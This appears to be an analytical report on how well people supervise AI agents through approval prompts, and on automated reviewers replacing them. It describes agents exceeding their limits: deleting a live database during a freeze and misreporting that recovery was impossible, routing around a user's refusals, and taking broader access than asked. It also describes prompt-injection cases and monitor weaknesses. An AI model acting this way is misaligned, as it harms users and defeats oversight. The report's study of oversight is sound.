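Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6% of the time, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

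Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue should produce such a decline, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work.

The decline is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic does not report how many testers had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one, or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would have made up more of the group that saw the dangerous prompt late, and that group's catch rate would have been lower even if nobody had tired.

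Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise dangerous commands or approved almost everything.

### How far does that result carry over to real work?

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and destroying the test environment would not have lost them work or angered a customer. A developer working on a live system has more reason to read what they approve, so the study may underestimate how careful people are when a mistake could do real harm.

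Two other features of the study, by contrast, would tend to make people more likely to catch the dangerous command than in real use. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The command was also unrelated to what the agent was doing, which should have made it stand out. When a real agent overreaches, its command usually looks like a plausible next step, as when an agent asked to clean up old branches set out to delete shared ones.

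Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the result is an average across testers and doesn't describe any individual. One tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none, or all of them may have read about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully would help a company only in the first case.

It is also unclear how well the testers could judge a command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in its chart caption. A professional software tester may not know what every shell command does.

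Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which is a good reason to want an independent replication. It published the study in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, where it also advertised that teams using the reviewer complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). But the measured catch rate is so low that a moderate bias would not change the conclusion. If the true rate were twice as high, people would still approve nearly three quarters of clearly dangerous commands.

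Some evidence from real work also suggests that manual approval lets seriously harmful actions through. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Flagged sessions are not typical, and a person did not necessarily see each harmful action, since the user's standing rules may have allowed it automatically.

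The programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about AI tools, responded the next day. He accepted the main point, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps would clearly not produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the automated reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison worried more about prompt injection than about accidents, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely solved it. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The command that is supposed to fetch them instead installs a second package that steals data. He could not see how any version of the automated reviewer would stop this. A person reading the approval prompt would also struggle to catch it.

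### Supervising an assistant through a simulated day

The catch rate was much higher in Yan's experiment, whose 113 participants had no software background. Of the assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

The group asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were not just refusing everything.

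The second group saw only the ten prompts that remained after a model filtered them, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The 35 people in the third group saw a prompt only when their own standing rules called for one. The table shows the share of people who approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Every action approved by hand | Prompts filtered by a model | User-written rules |
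|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

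The airport call shows why an approval may not always be a miss. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would be glad of it, and approving it may have been a considered choice. Excluding the call, the per-action group blocked about 68% of the overreach. They allowed the other third or so, including permanent deletion and access to bank records.

Fewer prompts did not raise the catch rate, even though the model's filtering raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70%. Yan had also told participants that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which gave them a reason to suspect each prompt. They still blocked slightly less than people who answered all 18 prompts, but Yan did not test this difference, and with groups of this size it could easily be chance. Fewer prompts may not have helped because 18 are too few to tire anyone, in which case there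 was no fatigue to relieve.

People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group, with a margin of error of 12 points. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment ended, but the result was similar without those additions.

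The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically. Every request to read private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of those requests without interfering with the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for them.

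It is less clear why this group approved so many of its prompts. One explanation is that the wariest people had chosen "never" and so did not see the prompts. But their automatic blocks count towards the group's total, and the group still blocked the least of the three. Setting a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data are not enough to test this, though participants in all three groups, including this one, reported a strong sense of control.

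The approvals also did not always match what people had said they wanted. Before the task, participants judged examples of similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group received a prompt to approve a kind of action they had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these prompts. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Doing so also had no consequences for them, since no money or messages were real.

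### Why 14% in one study and 60% in another?

The two experiments differ in nearly every respect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 experiment described below, gives a third point of comparison.

| Study | Prompts people should have refused | Other work at the same time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a session, sometimes after 50 or more others | A coding task | 13.6% |
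| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | None | 59.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | None | 45.0% |

Session length probably explains little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on, far less than Yan's participants did.

The plain wording of Yan's prompts could explain more. Anyone can judge whether they want an action described as "Read your recent bank transactions", but they would first have to work out what a shell command does.

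*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from.

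Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four prompt designs. The table shows each group's sensitivity (d′), calculated from its totals with the earlier formula.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
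| Also the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

People who were shown more information refused more actions, both dangerous and harmless. But their sensitivity was also higher, meaning they were better at telling the two apart. Most of this gain came from the added information. The further gain from stating an action's consequence could be chance, since each design had only 20 users.

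Better prompts therefore help, but reading them takes time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. Even with the barest prompt in this experiment, people caught dangerous actions at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, so poor wording is unlikely to fully explain the testers' low rate.

The remaining factors are the rarity of harmful requests and competing work. Half of the requests in the November experiment were harmful, and its designers expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare. Earlier research on rare targets supports this expectation. Yan's results are of little use for judging the effect of rarity, because even the group that saw a lower share of overreach saw it in 39% of its prompts.

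The other large difference is whether participants had competing work. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people who were also busy with a task. Participants worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé caused the agent to rank the wrong job candidate first.

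When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants later reported noticing something unusual. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped their work until they acknowledged it raised it to 25%. One participant said they had missed any warnings because they were "more focused on solving problems".

These people were not answering approval prompts, and some of the attacks would have been hard to spot even with full attention. Li and colleagues also had no comparison group that watched the agent without another task to do. Their results are consistent with the idea that people scrutinize an agent less when they have other work, but they don't measure the effect of that work.

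People may pay closer attention when an agent rarely asks and does so at an obvious decision point. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants almost always examined the action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. They avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people who used the sites without an agent, and two less often.

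Much of that success came from supervisors stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which they could do without spotting the manipulation. In 66% of their reports, supervisors said they had noticed no manipulation, compared with 59% among people working alone. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. A person asked to approve one product can judge it carefully and still overlook a better one beside it.

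No study separates these causes. That would require repeating Anthropic's experiment with the same commands while changing one factor at a time: how many of the prompts are dangerous, how the prompt describes them, how long the session lasts and whether the tester has other work. For now, the rarity of dangerous prompts and competing work seem the most plausible main causes, because prompt descriptions and session length leave most of the gap unexplained. Most developers also see approval prompts while doing other work, and few of those prompts are dangerous.

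### Checking and still missing the problem

A person who approves a dangerous action may have read the prompt and misjudged it, or may not have read it at all. Approval studies usually record only the click, so they can't distinguish the two. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did before accepting an agent's work. Its participants reviewed finished code rather than approval prompts, but the study shows where a review can fail.

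Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden mistake in two. One program with a hidden mistake kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

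Few of the misses came from people who had not looked. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but often the wrong kind, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to see what the evidence meant. Participants could find the billing mistake by trying a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero, or by reading the code closely.

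Beginners resolved about 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted.

The study also provides evidence about automation complacency, which predicts that people will check more carefully after they see the machine fail. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. This suggests that a single success can be enough to restore misplaced trust, though only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

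Participants improved after seeing their results, resolving 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, though practice may also have contributed. They checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks were better targeted in the second. Their confidence hardly changed.

Making the agent's work easier to inspect does not necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each. In the first study, participants could see a log of every step and take over at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

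The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found mistakes faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they had missed a mistake. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The samples are small, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues identify the risk that, in any prompt, a clear explanation of a wrong action can make the action more persuasive.

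### What practitioners say they do

Developers describe their habits as more careful than the experiments suggest, though many admit to lapses. In their October 2026 survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
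| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

If the first two answers are accurate, many practitioners save their attention for requests that could do damage. That would be reasonable, and they could approve 97% of requests while still catching a good share of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against this interpretation, because testers approved most of its commands even though they were clearly dangerous. But the testers and the practitioners who gave those answers were different people, and nobody has yet compared how carefully a group of developers say they read requests with how many planted commands the same group catches.

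Self-reports probably make people seem more careful than they are. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's confidence barely predicted whether they had caught a mistake, and Salerno and colleagues think the reported share of people who have grown less careful is probably too low. The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, and they may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

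The 18 interviews illustrate how the lapses happen. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third often approved without much thought when rushing. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as proof of what a user wants, since they may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

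Refusing a dangerous request may not prevent the harm. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while fixing a fault. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the developer could not tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals. In experiments that count a refusal as a catch, the catch rate overstates how often harm is prevented if the agent can reach the same result through a command that needs no approval.

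## How have the first companies to deploy agents handled approval?

Many programmers stopped answering approval prompts once they got used to their agents, and companies that make coding agents then made automated review the default. Firms that use agents for other work have mostly kept people more involved in each task, but they rely more on limiting what the agent can do than on asking for approval of every action.

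### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

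Anthropic believes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". But experienced users may simply have stopped looking, and the rise in interruptions may have other causes.

Longer turns could be one of those reasons. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's message set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If every user had a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 11% of 12-action turns. Interruptions could therefore rise from 5% to 9% of turns even if experienced users watched each action slightly less closely. This is only an illustration, because the study rated people's expertise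 at the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the common reasons Anthropic listed did not include stopping a dangerous action.

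The comparison is also partly between different people. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start.

Both readings are probably partly right. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. This suggests that many users supervise the direction of the work but largely leave the methods to the agent, including the choice of a command that deletes the wrong branches.

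### Rules that allow almost anything

Users can also avoid prompts by writing standing rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A narrow rule can be sensible, such as one that allows only the command that runs a project's tests. But 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. An agent with that permission can write a Python program that deletes a folder and run it without asking. If both figures are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had approved almost anything in advance. Some may not have realised that allowing Python also allows the agent to delete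 files.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The first figure is a better measure of how many people had given up on approval, because a single click on a harmless command is enough to put someone in the 62%.

A session without checks may carry little risk if the programmer runs the agent on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran on such machines and how many had access to real files and passwords.

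### How automated review became the default

In late March 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of auto mode, which hands approval prompts to an automated reviewer. Before that, users who wanted fewer prompts mainly had to choose between using a sandbox, which they had to configure for each new capability, and turning off the checks. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode for individual subscribers on the Pro plan.

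On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect on 14 August, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* for the technology site 9to5Mac.

Anthropic kept auto mode optional for organisations on its Enterprise plan and for anyone who used Claude through the developer interface or another company's cloud, so that administrators had time to review the change. It planned to switch these customers over within about a month. On 19 September it moved them to a version of the reviewer that ran on the server at no extra charge, and a few days later it added a feature that estimated how many of a user's recent prompts auto mode could have handled.

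At the end of September, auto mode became the default in Claude Code on every plan and cloud provider. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* attributes this change to version 2.1.283, and Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, wrote on 28 September that auto mode had been the default since that version. Enterprise customers therefore got the new default about six weeks after individual subscribers.

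In late November, Claude Code still started in manual approval for organisations whose accounts Anthropic had configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, though their users could switch. Administrators at other organisations could choose a different default or turn auto mode off. Claude Code also starts in manual approval when a script runs it with no person present, and it then denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it.

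On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in a different group of products: most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

There is less evidence for this extension, because the test results Anthropic had published were for Claude Code. Many users of the apps aren't programmers, so replacing their approval of shell commands probably loses little. But they can judge whether they want to send a particular email or share a particular document.

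### Who the new default affected

The August change moved people who had never chosen a setting to a default in which a model reviewed actions. Most of them would have been answering prompts by hand before. People who had set Claude Code to skip all checks kept that setting, although they might see a one-time prompt offering to switch.

Checks became stricter for people who switched to auto mode after writing very broad rules. Auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so the commands that rule allowed go to the automated reviewer. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

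Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask what the user wants, unless the user's instructions depend on a question. In its February study, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of the times it stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting.

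This matters most for vague requests such as "clean up old branches." The automated reviewer can block a deletion that goes too far, but only asking the user would establish which branches they wanted to remove. Auto mode does return to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Other companies besides Anthropic have made this change. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe an automated reviewer in the code editor Cursor. It is on by default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode.

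Gomes and McPeak contrast the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions that had previously been blocked for some enterprise customers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of chats and a chat can contain many actions. The fall in interruptions may still have been large, but these figures do not measure it.

### What three enthusiastic customers still approve by hand

On the day it announced the new default, Anthropic published accounts from three companies already using auto mode. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) spoke to staff at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company. Anthropic chose these customer stories to promote its product, and they don't report how many harmful actions got through. They are more informative about which actions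 these customers, though satisfied, still wouldn't hand over to auto mode.

Engineers at Nuro hated answering approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip the checks. Kai Zhou, a software engineer there, started building a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out.

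Zhou now usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. An agent he once started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, so blocking them doesn't depend on the automated reviewer.

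Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Chad Kunsman, who works on its cloud systems, still verifies every action himself when an agent is working on the live systems that customers depend on. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said.

One team at Gusto found that the automated reviewer had denied at least one action in about 10% of the team's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer was useful, but a denial rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many of the actions were dangerous.

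Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and later made auto mode the company's default. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, configured his own setup so auto mode would not approve emails or Slack messages. He said the rollout would be "very dangerous" if employees built their own workflows and the company had no records of what the agents did.

The three men wanted to review much the same actions, those that would reach another person or change a live system, and they let the agent write and test code on its own. This division is reasonable because draft code is easy to discard and can be reviewed later. But each man decided for himself which actions to review, so a less careful colleague at the same company might not have reviewed them.

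### Agents in finance, operations and customer service

Outside programming, developers often build the limits into the agent. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents in regular use or in a pilot. Finance and banking was among the most common fields, accounting for 44% of the agents whose developers reported a field.

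Of the agents that 60 practitioners described, 68% could run at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Teams limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow.

These figures show that agents seldom ran for long without a person involved, but that person did not necessarily approve each action. They might authorise a payment, answer a question or just read the result. Ten steps is also not especially short, since Claude Code averaged about 10 actions per user message in the 400,000-session study, and sometimes took more than 100. A clearer difference is that developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20 interviewed teams.

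One of these agents helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. A model scores its confidence in each response. Experts see the responses with low scores and a random sample of the rest, so the team can also find mistakes the model was confident about.

In operations, one agent recommends fixes for technical faults and an engineer carries them out. Another investigates faults but can only read the live system and write a report, so even a bad mistake could not make the fault worse. Customer-facing agents tended to have tighter limits, such as fixed sequences of actions, a set list of documents to consult and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

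Waiting for a person may also be less of a burden in this kind of work. About two thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. The other five had agents that needed to respond in real time, including voice agents. A two-minute wait for approval would be noticeable on a phone call but would add little to an insurance request that already takes hours.

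Pan and colleagues recruited mostly through professional networks and events, and the teams they interviewed were concentrated in the Americas. They warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The survey predates the models of 2026, and developers may have loosened the limits since.

Anthropic's broader but less detailed February study examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If companies could reliably identify the irreversible actions, they could ask people to approve only those, or one action in 125.

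A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may give agents the harder tasks.

The study is weaker evidence about finance or customer service than its size suggests, because software engineering made up nearly half of the actions and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Claude itself classified the actions. Anthropic could not see the rest of its customers' systems, so a person may have later reviewed some actions that appeared to have no human involvement.

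### What approval would have changed in known incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but he reported that it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

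Lemkin had instructed the model in writing to get his approval for each action, but the software did not enforce this. A prompt from the harness making clear that the command would erase data would probably have saved the database, because Lemkin was following the work closely and had already forbidden changes. He later restored the data, even though the agent had told him he couldn't.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan. The separation is the stronger protection because it works even for a user who approves everything without reading.

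The evidence is less clear for an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment. The newspaper said the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon disputed that account and blamed "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It added that the outage was limited to one region and one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

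Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. The public accounts don't establish whether the engineer had turned this step off or had approved the deletion. The Financial Times also reported that the change did not need a second person's approval, though such changes normally do. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This remedy makes sense on both accounts, because a colleague might have noticed either the excessive access or the plan to delete the environment.

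Anthropic has described three cases in which an automated reviewer stopped agents used by its own staff. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, the agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

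These cases show that an automated reviewer can prevent serious harm without a person. But Anthropic picked them for an announcement promoting auto mode, so they can't be used to estimate how many similar actions the reviewer missed. A careful person might have stopped all three, although the cluster shutdown came during a long session, when people tend to catch fewer problems.

A check can also fail because nobody is there to answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises a version of Claude Code released on 1 July 2026 that let the agent carry on if the user did not answer its question within 60 seconds. Anthropic reversed this within days, and the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, list the timer as opt-in.

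The timer applied to the agent's questions about how to proceed, which are separate from permission prompts. Even with these questions switched on and working as designed, a user who stepped away could return to find that the agent had guessed the answer to an important one.

In September Anthropic took the opposite approach to an especially dangerous kind of delete command, which still prompts the user for approval in auto mode. If nobody answers within two minutes, the software denies the command and suggests that the agent rewrite it, so the session can continue unattended.

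## Why would an organisation drop approval before it knows that is safe?

An organisation can see every working day what approvals cost it. Few organisations have measured how often their agents' actions are harmful or how many of the harmful ones reviewers catch, so most cannot tell how much harm approvals prevent. An organisation may also pay for only part of the damage when a harmful action gets through, in which case dropping approval can save it money even when other people would be better off if it kept the check.

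### The break-even point

The test of whether a prompt is worth a user's time to read also works for a firm. A check is worth its cost when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the base rate, d is the catch rate, L is the firm's loss from a harmful action, and c is the cost of one approval. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who still verifies actions on live systems himself, told Vorwerck that he makes a similar calculation, weighing the time he saves against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be".

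Suppose an approval takes 8 seconds, about the average in Yan's experiment, and the reviewer's time costs $90 an hour. Each approval then costs $0.20. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful and costs the firm $5,000, an average loss of $0.50 per action. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves the firm $0.45 per action, so the firm keeps the check because it saves more than it costs. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the saving falls to about $0.07, which is less than the cost of the approval, so the firm drops the check.

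Now suppose each harmful action also costs outsiders $50,000, perhaps because it exposes customers' records. The reviewer who catches 13.6% of them now prevents an average of $0.75 of damage per action, nearly four times the cost of the approval. The firm itself still saves only $0.07 per action, so it drops the check.

| Catch rate | Loss from a harmful action | Value of one approval | Cost of one approval |
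|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5,000, to the firm | $0.45 | $0.20 |
| 13.6% | $5,000, to the firm | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| 13.6% | $55,000, to the firm and outsiders | $0.75 | $0.20 |

With these figures, the firm needs a catch rate above 40% to break even. It could try to reach that with better prompts, but people take longer to read them. In the November 2026 experiment on prompt design, the best prompt raised the catch rate to 76% but took 33 seconds to answer. That prompt would cost the firm $0.83 and save it $0.38, though it would be worth $4.18 if the firm also counted outsiders' losses.

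The inequality leaves out the time an agent spends waiting and the cost of refusing harmless actions. Both make approval more expensive.

### Savings now, harm later

Answering 100 prompts a day takes $20 of someone's time, and the firm starts saving that money the day it drops approval. The harm takes much longer to appear. With the figures above, this person would see a harmful action about once every 100 working days and, at a catch rate of 13.6%, would stop one about every three years. Over those three years, dropping approval would save the firm nearly $15,000 and lead to one additional $5,000 loss.

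The firm may therefore learn very little from a trial period. Over 60 working days, each person's agent would take 6,000 actions that used to need approval, and there is a 55% chance that none of them would be harmful. After a quarter with no harmful actions, a manager could easily conclude that approval had never been necessary.

The average loss can also hide rare disasters. Losses would average $5,000 if 99 harmful actions cost $1,000 each and the hundredth cost $401,000. The $401,000 loss would then occur about once in a million actions, so a small team might never see one and would underestimate what the check was worth.

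### What the productivity figures count

Waiting and interruptions may cost far more than reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of its automated reviewer complete about 25% more pull requests. If removing prompts caused the whole difference, it would be worth about $180 a day for a developer whose time costs $720 a day. That is $1.80 per prompt at 100 prompts a day, so even a human reviewer who caught 90% of harmful actions would not be worth keeping. If removing prompts caused only a tenth of the difference, it would be worth $0.18 per prompt.

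Anthropic does not explain how it made the comparison, and self-selection could account for much of the gap. Developers who choose automated review may have been more productive already. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for AI coding tools in general. Before early adopters started using the tools, their output was nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers.

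The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. To deal with self-selection, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control for company-wide trends.

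Output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to roughly 50% in the estimate with the strictest controls. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so the study cannot show how much of it AI caused. A 25% gain from changing the approval setting would be about twice the initial gain from adopting AI at this company. The tools have improved, so a gain that large is possible, but its size is a reason to doubt that the setting caused all of it.

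The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures are for reviews of finished code, not approval prompts, but they show what a company did when agents produced more than its staff could check.

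The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses security incidents, some defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company's target was based on merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but not the loss of human review.

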